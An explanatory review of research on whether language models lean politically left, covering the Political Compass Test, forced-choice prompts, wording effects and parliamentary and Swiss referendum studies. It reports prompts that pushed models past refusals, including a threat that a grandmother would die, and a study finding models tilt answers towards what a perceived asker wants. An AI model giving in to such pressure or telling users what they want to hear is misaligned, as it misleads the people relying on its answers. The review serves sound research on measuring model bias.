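Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, used the PCT's statements but did not rely on its scoring for their main result. They asked the model to answer as itself, as an average Democrat and as an average Republican, then checked which party's answers its own resembled. They repeated this 100 times with the statements in random order and averaged the answers.

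One of the statements is "I'd always support my country, whether it was right or wrong". On a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), the model's own answers averaged 1.42, compared with 1.43 when it answered as a Democrat and 2.41 when it answered as a Republican. Across all 62 statements, the model's own answers had a correlation of 0.96 with the imitation Democrat's and −0.12 with the imitation Republican's. The second figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the model's own answers were unrelated to the Republican's rather than opposed to them. They were opposed only to an imitation radical Republican's, with a correlation of −0.86. For imitation supporters from other countries, the correlation was 0.98 with a British Labour supporter and 0.97 with a supporter of Lula, Brazil's left-wing president.

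As a control, the researchers had ChatGPT write 62 non-political statements about topics such as holidays and pets. ChatGPT's own answers to these agreed strongly with those it gave when imitating a Democrat and when imitating a Republican, which suggests that the word "Democrat" did not by itself increase agreement.

The paper came out on 17 August 2023. The Washington Post's headline was "ChatGPT leans liberal, research shows", according to ArnoldIT's *Accidental Bias or a Finger on the Scale?* (2023). Forbes and Politico also covered the paper. The Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, collected expert comments on it. In one, the engineering professor Duc Pham treated the bias as established and suggested that it came from the training data.

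### The dispute over Motoki and colleagues

Within three days of publication, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, had put the 62 statements to ChatGPT themselves. They described the results in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. On Mastodon, Narayanan listed four flaws in the paper. Pixel Envy's *Claims About ChatGPT’s Supposed Liberal Bias Are Wildly Overstated* quotes the list: the wrong model, a trick prompt that got around refusals, an effect of the order of the parties, and a prompt so long that the model stopped following the task. Narayanan called each flaw fatal on its own, but they are not equally serious.

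Motoki and colleagues tested text-davinci-003, which Jiang and colleagues had also used for their personality claim. Motoki's team reasoned that OpenAI describes ChatGPT as based on its GPT-3.5 series, which includes text-davinci-003. The University of East Anglia, where Motoki works, announced the research as using "version 3.5". Narayanan and Kapoor replied that ChatGPT did not run on that model under either of its settings. The paper was therefore wrong to name ChatGPT in its title. But the error may not have changed the result much, because Colin Fraser posted tests on Twitter in which ChatGPT gave the same general result with the original prompt.

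Refusals to answer matter more. OpenAI said in February 2023 that it trains ChatGPT to decline to give opinions on controversial political questions. When Narayanan and Kapoor asked the models for their opinions on the 62 statements, GPT-4 refused for 52 and answered directly for 5. GPT-3.5, which most people were using because it was free, refused for 33 and answered directly for 24. For the remaining statements, the models said they had no personal opinions but then gave one. When the researchers made the models choose from a list of options, both answered directly about 80% of the time. With the original study's prompt, text-davinci-003 never refused.

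That prompt asked for the statement, the model's choice, the Democrat's choice and the Republican's choice on one line in a fixed format. AI Snake Oil guesses that it worked so well because programmers often ask for a fixed format so that another program can read the output, and OpenAI has probably trained its models to comply. The count of refusals is somewhat generous, though, because it includes answers in which ChatGPT reported what scientists or economists think, and a model could show a political slant through the experts it cites.

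Fraser's test of the party order most weakened the claim that ChatGPT leans left. ChatGPT agreed more often with the Democrat when the prompt mentioned the Democrat first, and more often with the Republican when it mentioned the Republican first. It sided with whichever party came first 81% of the time, according to the posts quoted in Birchtree's *Figuring out how to report on the fundamental chaos of LLMs*.

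The prompt's format may explain this. The model writes its own answer, then the first party's, then the second party's, and each answer is influenced by those before it. If the model tends to repeat itself, it will give the first party an answer similar to its own. Swapping the parties would then change the imitation Democrat more than the model's own opinions, and we could learn little about either from the correlation of 0.96. The model's own answers could still be left-wing. Motoki and colleagues also plotted them on the political compass, where the model's answers overlapped heavily with the Democrat's, although individual runs sometimes crossed to the other side of an axis.

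Running the prompt 100 times could not have revealed this problem. The researchers shuffled the statements between runs, but their prompt always put the Democrat before the Republican, so averaging the runs reduced random variation but not the order effect.

Shuffling the statements does help with one problem caused by the long prompt. Fraser found strong evidence that ChatGPT began to answer every question the same way after a while. If text-davinci-003 did that too, the repeated answers would have affected all 62 statements about equally, because each was equally likely to come late in the list. This would shrink the differences between statements but not create a correlation with one party.

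AI Snake Oil also objects that the standard of comparison was the model's own imitations of Democrats and Republicans. No actual Democrats or Republicans answered the questions, although survey data on their opinions existed. One of the paper's checks supports this objection. When the model imitated a member of the military, its answers were closer to the imitation Democrat's than to the imitation Republican's, even though American veterans and serving members lean Republican. Motoki and colleagues count this as further evidence of bias towards Democrats. It is equally good evidence that the model was poor at imitating people, and the main result depends on its imitations of partisans.

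The original paper partly answers such doubts by reporting similar results with a ten-point scale and with a second questionnaire, the Political Coordinates test from the website IDRlabs. In both checks, however, ChatGPT still supplied the partisan answers used for comparison. Motoki's later study addressed a different complaint, that people don't use chatbots by filling in questionnaires. It had ChatGPT write texts from a general, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective. PsyPost's *Scientists reveal ChatGPT's left-wing bias and how to jailbreak it* reports that the general texts were closer to the left-wing ones overall, but closer to the right-wing ones on American military supremacy. This method removes the forced choice, but it still compares the general texts with the model's own idea of what the left and the right believe.

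Fujimoto and Takemoto retested ChatGPT in *Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT* (2023), again using the IDRlabs test among others. They concluded that ChatGPT was less biased than earlier studies had suggested, but did not rule out a bias. The IDRlabs test is a weak basis for a firm conclusion either way. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues point out that the same website offers a test of which Greek god the visitor most resembles.

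Some of the press overcorrected. *Study reveals left-wing bias in ChatGPT's responses*, by midian182 on the technology site TechSpot, first reported the bias as a discovery. The site added a correction on 20 August, and the headline now ends with "(Correction: it doesn't)". Narayanan and Kapoor had made the narrower claim that the paper provided little evidence of ChatGPT expressing liberal views to users, though they thought it might well do so.

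### How the PCT turns answers into a position

Most of the other claims rely on the PCT's own scores. The website does not publish its formula, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked it out by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a formula to the coordinates the site returned. The fitted formula's typical error was about 0.003 points on sets of answers held back from the fitting.

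Each answer has a weight. For "The rich are too highly taxed", the weights that Motoki and colleagues used are −7 for "Strongly disagree", −5 for "Disagree", 0 for "Agree" and +1 for "Strongly agree", where negative numbers mean left. If $E$ is the sum of a respondent's economic weights and $S$ the sum of the social ones, then

$$\text{economic score} = \frac{E}{8} + 0.38 \qquad \text{social score} = \frac{S}{19.5} + 2.41$$

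The divisors fit the sums to the scale. The added constants correct for lopsided weights. "Agree" has a weight of 0 for every statement, while the weights for disagreement run from −10 to +8. With the constants, a respondent who answers at random scores about zero on average.

Papers disagree about how many statements count towards each axis. Gurgurov and colleagues give 17 economic and 45 social ones. Debevc and colleagues found 18 and 43, plus a statement about "predator multinationals" and monopolies that counts for neither. When they tested this statement by hand on the website, changing the answer didn't change the coordinates. The weights in Motoki and colleagues' appendix also divide into 18, 43 and 1, so Debevc and colleagues' count has better support. Both versions of the scoring use the same offsets and divisors.

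Giving the same answer to every statement affects a model's social score more than its economic score. Half of the 18 economic statements are left-wing and half are right-wing, so a habit of agreeing or disagreeing mostly cancels out. But 31 of the 43 social statements express an authoritarian view and only 12 a libertarian one. The same kind of imbalance made some language models look neurotic in the personality tests.

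For a model that always answers "Strongly agree", the 31 authoritarian statements contribute +64 and the 12 libertarian ones −26, for a sum of 38. The social score is therefore 38/19.5 + 2.41 = 4.36. On the economic axis, the right-wing statements contribute +13 and the left-wing ones −16, for a sum of −3, so the economic score is −3/8 + 0.38 = 0.005. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of this table.

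| Answer to all 62 statements | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 0.0 | −4.36 (libertarian) |
| Disagree | −0.2 | −2.41 (libertarian) |
| Agree | +0.4 | +2.41 (authoritarian) |
| Strongly agree | 0.0 | +4.36 (authoritarian) |

To show how misleading a single test can be, Debevc and colleagues give the example of a model that always chooses the first option and lands at (0.0, +4.36). They say this option is "Strongly Disagree", which seems to be a slip, because by the weights above that answer leads to −4.36. Strong disagreement with spanking children and with the death penalty would also be unlikely to make a respondent's score authoritarian. The model would land at +4.36 if "Strongly agree" came first.

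*More human than human* listed "strongly disagree" first in its prompt, as do the prompts that Röttger and colleagues print. With that order, a model that tended to pick the first option would look libertarian, which is how the studies described ChatGPT. It would not look economically left-wing, because giving the same answer to every question never moves the economic score more than 0.4 points from zero. ChatGPT's left-wing score is therefore much harder to explain by a habit of picking the same option than its libertarian score is.

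Chance is a bigger problem on the economic axis. There are fewer economic statements and each one counts for more, so random answers produce economic scores with a standard deviation of about 2.0, compared with 1.2 on the social axis. A respondent who guessed at random could easily get an economic score of −1.5 on a single test.

### With and without a forced choice

In February 2024, Röttger and colleagues searched for every article that had used the Political Compass Test (PCT) on a language model and found 12. All 12 tested a version of GPT-3.5, and only five tested any other model. Ten used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers. One team described such a prompt as giving the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases". Eight articles did not report settings such as temperature, and six of those probably asked each question only once, at a setting where the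 answer can change between runs. Only three went beyond repeating the same prompt and checked whether their results held up when the test was changed.

Röttger's team then ran their own experiments on ten models, with the temperature at zero. They first gave the models each statement and the four options without instructions to choose one. Both versions of GPT-4 and one of the two versions of GPT-3.5 never picked an option. The other version of GPT-3.5 chose an option for one of the 62 statements. Llama 2 gave valid answers to between 6.5% and 45.2% of the statements, depending on its size. The highest rate was 75.8%, from a version of Mistral 7B.

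In a sample of 100 invalid answers, only six were outright refusals. Although 95 included a remark that the model could not hold opinions, 63 gave arguments for both sides and 22 gave arguments for one side. A pollster would count a person who answered this way as undecided, but the PCT has no way to record that.

Next, the researchers added increasingly forceful instructions. The mildest was to answer only with an option's label. The most extreme said that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model didn't choose. GPT-3.5 gave at least 80.6% valid answers under every forceful prompt, while GPT-4 gave few or none. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt mentioned terrible consequences. The choice of forcing prompt therefore also determines which models can be scored.

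Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes a side only under pressure, that side is poor evidence of its politics. One could reply that people also reveal a lean when a pollster pushes them to choose, and that a forced answer may indicate how the model would slant a text on the same subject. Whether it does is an empirical question that a forced-choice test can't settle.

### Ten wordings of one question

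The researchers tested the effect of wording on GPT-3.5 (version 1106) and Mistral 7B (version 0.1), because only these models nearly always gave a valid answer. They replaced the opening question, "What is your opinion on the following proposition", with nine near-synonyms and kept the statements, the options and a forcing prompt about the user's job the same. The table shows, for each model, the two wordings whose scores differed most.

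| Model | Opening question | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | How the model "perceives" the proposition | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | A request to state its opinion | −3.2 | −4.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Its "perspective" on the proposition | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | How it "perceives" the proposition | −6.0 | −3.5 |

Each pair is about three points apart on the compass, which is further than the PCT website placed Joe Biden from Donald Trump before the 2020 election. The word "perceive" moved GPT-3.5 towards the economic centre and Mistral away from it, so a researcher could not correct for each wording by subtracting the same amount from every model's score.

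Both models stayed on the same side of most statements under all ten wordings of the prompt, but GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its thoughts, and disagreed when asked for its view.

Both models stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant under all ten wordings, so the wording didn't change the direction of their lean. But choosing a different synonym could have changed whether GPT-3.5 appeared further left than another model, or whether an update appeared to have moved it towards the centre. The ten results are also less independent than ten people's answers would be, because they all come from the same model, the same statements and the same order of options.

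### Writing an answer instead of choosing one

In their last experiment, Röttger and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options and asked the same two models, in separate prompts, to write a post for a personal blog, an opinion piece, and what they would say on a podcast. The prompts still required a clear stance so that the researchers could compare the results with the multiple-choice ones. GPT-4 then classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human judgements almost perfectly in a sample of 200 texts.

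On about a third of the statements (19 for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral), the model agreed under most multiple-choice prompts but disagreed under most writing prompts. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement. The researchers report that both models gave more right-leaning and more libertarian answers in writing than in multiple choice.

The paper's percentages for this shift are based on small counts. Of the economic answers that changed, 4 of 6 moved to the right for GPT-3.5 and 7 of 10 for Mistral. Of the social answers that changed, 11 of 13 and 9 of 13 moved towards the libertarian side. The PCT's design could also produce much of the shift without any change in political outlook, because every change was from agreement to disagreement. A left-leaning model mostly agrees with left-wing economic statements, so when it starts to disagree with more statements,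 its economic answers will tend to move right. On the social axis, disagreement is the libertarian answer to 31 of 43 statements (72%), which is close to the 69% of Mistral's social changes that were in the libertarian direction.

It seems more likely that both models became more inclined to argue against whatever proposition they had to write about. In the sample that humans checked, 79% of the texts disagreed with the statement and 16% agreed. The result still counts against the multiple-choice scores, since a third of the stances changed when the model wrote prose. But it isn't good evidence that ChatGPT was more right-wing than its test scores indicated. The paper reports the direction in which answers changed but doesn't give a new position on the compass, so the models may well have stayed on the left.

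The written answers also depended on the wording of the prompt. GPT-3.5 took opposite stances under different writing prompts for 13 statements, and Mistral did for 10. Both counts are lower than with multiple choice, though the researchers note that a general tendency to disagree would also make the answers look more stable.

### Agreement on the direction

One argument for the original claims is that very different tests agree. Results on Rozado's 11 instruments leaned left. Gurgurov and colleagues report that Rutinowski and colleagues found progressive leanings in ChatGPT on eight political tests, and describe a study by Ceron and colleagues that covered voting advice questions from seven European countries. The larger models in that study leaned left overall, but a single left-right score would hide that they were left-wing on climate and right-wing on law and order.

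Hartmann and colleagues' negated version of the PCT is stronger evidence than a count of tests. They rewrote the PCT in five ways, one of which reversed the meaning of the statements. If GPT-3.5 had scored on the libertarian left only because it agreed or disagreed too often, the negated statements should have moved it to the other side. It moved considerably closer to the centre but stayed in the same quadrant. Averaging the two versions cancels out such a habit, as a balanced questionnaire does, and the average is still on the libertarian left, though with a smaller lean than in the original test. However, the researchers ran each version only once, and models often handle negated statements badly.

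Agreement among tests is weaker evidence when the tests share flaws. Most of these studies forced the model to choose an answer, and most tested GPT-3.5. A tendency to pick the first option could have produced the libertarian result in all the PCT studies. The left-wing economic result doesn't have this problem, because repeating any single answer wouldn't produce it, and it persisted across ten wordings in two models from different companies. Tests of newer models have mostly found a lean in the same direction, though results differed greatly between prompts and languages.

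Debevc and colleagues note that the PCT has been online since 2001, apparently without substantial revision, and that its zero point may not match the position of the average voter in any country today. A model that scores −3 is to the left of a point chosen by the test's creators. The comparison with German and Dutch parties avoids this problem because it uses the parties' positions on the same statements instead of a zero point. However, an overlap of 72% with the Greens means little until we know the overlap with the other parties.

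Röttger and colleagues recommend local claims, about how a model answers in a particular setting, over global ones. Their evidence could support the claim that GPT-3.5 1106 gives libertarian-left answers to the PCT when a prompt forces it to choose, and that it often takes a different stance when it writes a blog post. They don't conclude that asking about a model's politics is meaningless. Companies train chatbots towards particular default behaviour, so it makes sense to ask what those defaults are. But the models in the study had a fixed default on some statements and something closer to a range of opinions on others.

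In a later Manhattan Institute report, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado partly agrees with his critics. He concedes that political tests have calibration biases of their own and that forced choices do not reflect how people typically use chatbots. He instead combines four methods, one of which compares text written by AI systems with the language of Republicans and Democrats.

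## Do newer models still lean left when the test is varied?

Most of the studies in the ChatGPT dispute tested GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. Whether its successors lean left depends partly on what counts as leaning. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes political bias from a political worldview. A model has a political bias if it takes the same side on a statement however a researcher words the question. To have a political worldview, it must also be consistent across statements, either by taking the same side on related questions within a policy area such as migration, or by staying on the left or the right across policy areas.

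Ceron and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2, on 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries. For each statement, they prepared three paraphrases, a negated version and a version with the opposite meaning. They used six instructions, each with the two answer labels in both orders, and sampled 30 answers to every prompt. They counted a model's answers to a statement as reliable only if the model clearly favoured one side, kept to it when the statement was paraphrased or the labels were reversed, and switched sides when the meaning was reversed, which a model that agrees with everything would not do.

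Larger models were more reliable. On paraphrased statements, Llama 2 70B was about as consistent as six students who answered a sample of the same statements. Its kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.89, and theirs was 0.90. A consistent respondent switches sides when a statement is negated, so kappa should then be close to −1. The students reached −0.69, but Llama 2 70B reached only −0.36. The two smallest models did no better on negations than random answers would.

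On the statements that passed every test, the models sided more often with left-wing parties than with right-wing ones. Right-wing parties disagree with more of the statements, which could produce this result by itself, so Ceron and colleagues also counted the models' agreements and disagreements separately, and found the left lean in both. But the larger models took a right-wing stance on law and order and no clear side on migration. Because of these exceptions, the models showed a political bias but did not meet both conditions for a worldview.

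### What newer models answer by default

In the preprint *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested six newer models in April 2026: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used the PCT, along with 25 questions from a Pew Research Center quiz and 1,540 from surveys of Pew's large American Trends Panel. For the panel questions, they had real answers from people who lean towards the Democrats or the Republicans, so unlike Motoki's team, they didn't need a model to imitate partisans.

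The researchers compared a model with each group using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers must move along the scale, on average, to turn one distribution into another. In an invented example, a question has four ordered options and the model picks the first. If 60% of Democrats choose the first option, 20% the second and 10% each of the others, their answers are on average 0.7 steps from the model's. Dividing by the largest possible distance, three steps, gives 0.23. If Republicans split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% across the same options, their distance is 2.0 steps, or 0.67, so the model's answer counts as closer to the Democrats'.

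When the prompt gave no information about who was asking, all six models leaned left on all three tests. They were closer to the Democrats on 57–63% of the panel questions. On the PCT, which Törnberg and Schimmel scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), Llama 4 Maverick averaged −0.42 and the other five between −1.10 and −1.23.

A preference for the first option can't explain these PCT scores. In this study, unlike in the earlier ChatGPT prompts, the first option was "Strongly agree". Törnberg and Schimmel code 36 of the 62 statements as right-wing and 20 as left-wing, so a model that always picked the first option would get a right-wing score of 2 × (36 − 20) / 62 = +0.52. A model that strongly disagreed with everything would score −0.52, which could explain Llama 4 Maverick's score but not the others.

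The test's usual scoring leads to the same conclusion. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave the PCT to models including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large. In English, these four scored between −4.9 and −6.3 on the economic axis and between −5.3 and −6.1 on the social axis. A model can't score that far out on either axis by repeating one answer, so that habit can't explain these scores, though it might explain GPT-3.5's libertarian score.

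### When the asker is a conservative Republican

In the second part of their experiment, Törnberg and Schimmel kept the questions and options the same and added one sentence about the person asking. They used the PCT, the quiz and the 500 panel questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, which brought the total to 30,990 responses. One version began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another replaced "conservative Republican" with "progressive Democrat".

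Without the added sentence, the models were closer to the Democrats on 70–77% of the 500 questions. With the conservative asker, the share fell to 14–43%, with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 moving furthest, to 14–15%. On the PCT, five of the six models crossed the midpoint, including GPT-5, which went from −1.07 to +0.47. The sixth, GPT-4o, moved from −1.12 to −0.50 and stayed on the left. The progressive asker had a much smaller effect, raising the share of questions closer to the Democrats to 85–93%.

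Törnberg and Schimmel also tested the 30 most partisan questions with askers whose politics weren't stated. The table shows how far each model's answers were from Democrats' answers, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the largest possible distance).

| Model (April 2026) | No information | "Ordinary American" | Progressive Democrat | Conservative Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
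| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.75 |

The researchers report that the models shifted eight times as far to the right as to the left. On average over the 500 questions, the models came 0.081 closer to Republicans under one cue and 0.010 closer to Democrats under the other. The direction of this asymmetry is well supported, since it appeared in all six models, but the eightfold figure is not. When the researchers collected four answers to each question instead of one, the average movement towards the Democrats was zero, which makes any ratio meaningless. The measure can also miss movement to the left, because a model that goes from a moderate to an extreme left-wing answer may overshoot the average Democrat and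 end up no closer.

The difference is smaller when measured by the share of questions. The progressive cue raised the share on which models were closer to the Democrats by 10–17 points, and the conservative cue lowered it by 28–62. But a model that starts at 75% can rise by only 25 points and fall by 75. At the midpoints of the published ranges, the progressive cue moved the share about half as far as it could go, and the conservative cue about 60%. Most of the asymmetry may therefore come from where the models started.

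Törnberg and Schimmel accept that a ceiling is a natural explanation, and they use it to argue against the idea that training has made models resist conservative cues. Models that leaned further left by default moved further right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. They take this as a sign that the models adapt to their audience instead of holding to an ideology. The evidence for that is weak, because with six models a correlation has to reach 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual level. Also, if every model ended up in the same place under the conservative cue, those that started further left would have moved further whatever the reason.

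### Adapting to the asker, or following an instruction?

Read literally, the conservative sentence describes the user, but prompts that begin "As a..." often assign a role to the model. If the models treated it as a request for a conservative view, the result shows only that they can give one when asked. If they treated it as information about the user, conservatives and progressives who mention their politics may get different answers to the same question.

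Törnberg and Schimmel answer this objection partly with a further test. Before answering each of the 30 most partisan questions, a model had to name the option the asker wanted to hear. With no information about the asker, the models named the option most typical of Democrats 75% of the time and the one most typical of Republicans 11%. The figure for the Democratic option rose to 87% with the progressive asker and fell to 19% with the conservative one. They suggest that the default prompt already implies an asker who wants left-wing answers, and that a test of political bias partly measures the model's tendency to give the answers that person wants.

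The models' guesses about the asker correlate with their answers, but the test doesn't show which causes which. A model that picks an option for some other reason might also name it as the expected one. Törnberg and Schimmel treat the guesses as behaviour, not as a reliable account of how the models compute their answers. The guesses are also weak evidence of how the models interpret the conservative sentence, which is what the objection is about.

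Another of their results doesn't fit well with the idea that the models imagine a left-wing asker. When asked to describe the person most likely to be asking, the models mentioned a researcher, a pollster or someone similar in 94% of the descriptions, usually because of the multiple-choice format. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), they placed this person at 3.9 on average, almost exactly in the middle, even though they described the person as wanting Democratic answers.

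If the models lean left by default because they are answering a presumed academic, a different kind of asker should reduce the lean. An asker who claimed to be a retiree or an ordinary American moved the answers away from the Democrats by only about 0.03 on average, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. For the ordinary American, most of that small change came from GPT-5. Telling the models that a university researcher was asking also changed almost nothing. The lean therefore doesn't seem to depend much on an academic asker, although the models may predict that most people want the same answers.

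The best reply to the objection that the models were just following an instruction comes from two milder cues, which the main part of the paper barely discusses. In these, the asker claimed to work for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, or the Center for American Progress, a progressive one, and to be studying policy attitudes. Neither cue asked for a political viewpoint, yet the answers still moved in the expected directions, though less than with the explicit identities. Törnberg and Schimmel concede that the models were almost certainly following an instruction to some extent, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the larger shift that explains.

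*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) used a less ambiguous cue, a short biography of the user placed before unchanged questions from national election surveys. The biographies varied the user's political ideology, race, gender, age and education. The study tested ten models on contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Every model with enough usable answers moved to the left for a user who identified as liberal and to the right for one who identified as conservative. Stated ideology mattered considerably more than any other detail. A biography is hard to mistake for an instruction to play a role, so this result supports the view that models adapt to users.

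### Loaded terms and loaded premises

The wording of a question can also reveal the asker's politics without any biography. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that differed only in politically charged terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The seven open models switched sides in 16.9% of pairs and the three closed models in 4.2%. Across all ten models, answers to the two wordings differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and each wording shifted answers towards the side that uses it.

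Some of the switches might have happened with any rewording, but random variation would not favour one political direction. The researchers acknowledge that the terms are not perfect synonyms, so part of the effect may be a reasonable response to a slightly different question. Even so, anyone who writes a political questionnaire has to choose a term for the migrants, and that choice affects the score.

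The researchers also wrote questions with opposing premises, for instance about immigrants' contribution to economic growth or the pressure they put on public services. The average gap was larger on these questions, at 1.14 points, but it is harder to interpret. In the multiple-choice version, models rated their agreement with a statement from each side, and the researchers reversed the scores for one side. A model that gave every statement a 4 would score 4 on one set and 6 − 4 = 2 on the other. This two-point gap would look like sensitivity to premises, even though it came from the same tendency to agree and not from a change of opinion. The free-text version, in which the researchers found a particularly strong effect, doesn't have this flaw, but a model can discuss the premise it was given without adopting the politics behind it.

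### Does the lean survive other tests?

The PCT's own statements may make models look more left-wing than other questions would. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) compared the PCT with items from the World Values Survey, an academic survey with a documented development process. They used three versions of each statement and ten ways of introducing it, and nearly all the prompts allowed a free-text answer. They trained a classifier to label 88,110 responses from 11 models as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral.

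They define the bias towards statements from side $d$ (left or right) as the share of answers that agree minus the share that disagree, and the overall score as

$$\frac{\text{Bias}_{\text{right}} - \text{Bias}_{\text{left}}}{2}$$

which runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, and agrees with 40% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50% (invented numbers). Its two biases are 0.5 and −0.1, and its score is −0.3. A model that agrees with everything has a bias of 1 towards both sides and scores zero, so the formula cancels out the tendency to agree.

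No model in the study was clearly on the right. Base models were close to zero, and the versions trained to follow instructions were further left. GPT-4 was near the centre, and GPT-3.5 was strongly left-wing on the PCT but less so on the World Values Survey. For example, GPT-3.5 gave a right-wing answer on the PCT, agreeing that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support. On much the same subject, it gave a left-wing answer on the World Values Survey, agreeing that the government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the study doesn't show how far newer ones lean, but its results are a reason to distrust the size of any PCT score.

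Somebody has to select the statements in a questionnaire. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) instead had models vote on real motions from the Dutch (2,701), Norwegian (10,584) and Spanish (2,480) parliaments. They removed the introductions, which often argue for the motion, and kept only the action it called for. The models voted "for" or "against", and could also abstain on the Spanish motions.

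In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with the right, especially the far right. For the Dutch and Norwegian motions, Chen and colleagues also tried other answer labels, the reverse order and extra detail in the prompt. Small models sometimes changed their votes, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini rarely did. They report that the overall pattern stayed nearly the same.

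This is good evidence that the lean is not a peculiarity of questionnaires. But although the study is recent, its models are not, and most were small open ones with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The study also doesn't rule out that the models simply voted "for" too often. Some parties support far more motions than others, and a program that approved everything would agree most with those parties. Ceron and colleagues found that, on their statements, such a program would agree with left-wing and centre parties more than with right-wing ones. Without a similar check for the motions, we can't tell how much of the models' agreement with the left comes from the content of the motions.

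The researchers also placed models and parties on a map based on experts' ratings of the parties. On the Dutch map, the models were near the middle on social issues, well away from the progressive parties they often voted with. These results are compatible because models whose votes match no party closely will tend to land near the middle of such a map. A model described as "left-leaning" can therefore be some distance from any left-wing party.

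### Swiss referenda

The clearest evidence against a general left-wing lean comes from a study in Switzerland, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026). Barmettler first gave models the questions from Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application, and compared their answers with those of 184 elected members of the National Council. All 66 models analyzed clustered to the left of parliament's average position. They generally agreed most with the Social Democrats, the Greens or the centrist Green Liberals, and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

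He then had nine leading models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, vote on 48 federal referenda held between 2021 and 2026. In the main version, each model read a short official summary in German and answered yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time. Of the other eight models, five agreed most with the centrist party Die Mitte. On Smartvote, the models had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with Die Mitte, but on the referenda they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. Relative to the other parties, all eight agreed less with the left than they had on Smartvote.

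The change in format can't easily explain this reversal. Smartvote has a four-point scale, so a model that answers "rather yes" where a party answers "yes" still gets 94% agreement on that question, while a yes-or-no vote either matches or doesn't. That lowers agreement on the referenda for every party, but Barmettler relies on which party each model agreed with most.

He suggests that models may endorse progressive principles but reject specific laws once the costs are stated. Left-wing parties more often recommend change, so a model that rejects most proposals will agree with them less, even if it has no preference between left and right. This clearly fits Grok and Mistral Large, which voted yes on 3 and 8 of the 48 proposals respectively and rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. The other six models voted yes on 45–65% of the proposals, so a general aversion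 to change doesn't explain why they moved to the centre.

The models might look centrist because they remember the results of the Swiss referenda, which were in the news. GPT-5.4 matched the official outcome in 47 of 48 cases. Barmettler argues that remembering the results wouldn't determine which party a model agrees with. But centrist parties are often on the winning side in Swiss referenda, and to that extent a model that repeated the results would look centrist. He also compared votes held before and after the models' release dates and found no significant difference, which is evidence against memory being the whole explanation. This evidence is weak because the two models for which he gives figures had only eight later votes each, and both matched the outcome somewhat less often in those votes.

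The models still sided with the left on the parliamentary motions, which were also real proposals. This makes it harder to conclude that models are left-wing in the abstract but centrist about real decisions. However, the two studies used different generations of models, and a short demand for government action gives less information about costs than a summary of a law does. Testing the models from the Swiss study on the Dutch motions, along with a program that approves everything, would help separate these explanations.

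### The language of the questionnaire

Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave the PCT's official English, Spanish and French versions to five models, presenting each statement separately and repeating the whole test four times. The table shows the average economic score followed by the social score.

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.7, −3.9 | −3.5, −3.2 | −0.9, +0.3 |
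| GPT-4o | −5.7, −5.3 | −5.7, −6.7 | −6.6, −7.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.7, −6.1 | −5.8, −6.7 | −7.4, −6.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.3, −6.0 | −6.3, −6.4 | −6.0, −6.7 |
| Mistral Large | −4.9, −5.3 | −6.6, −6.6 | −6.2, −7.4 |

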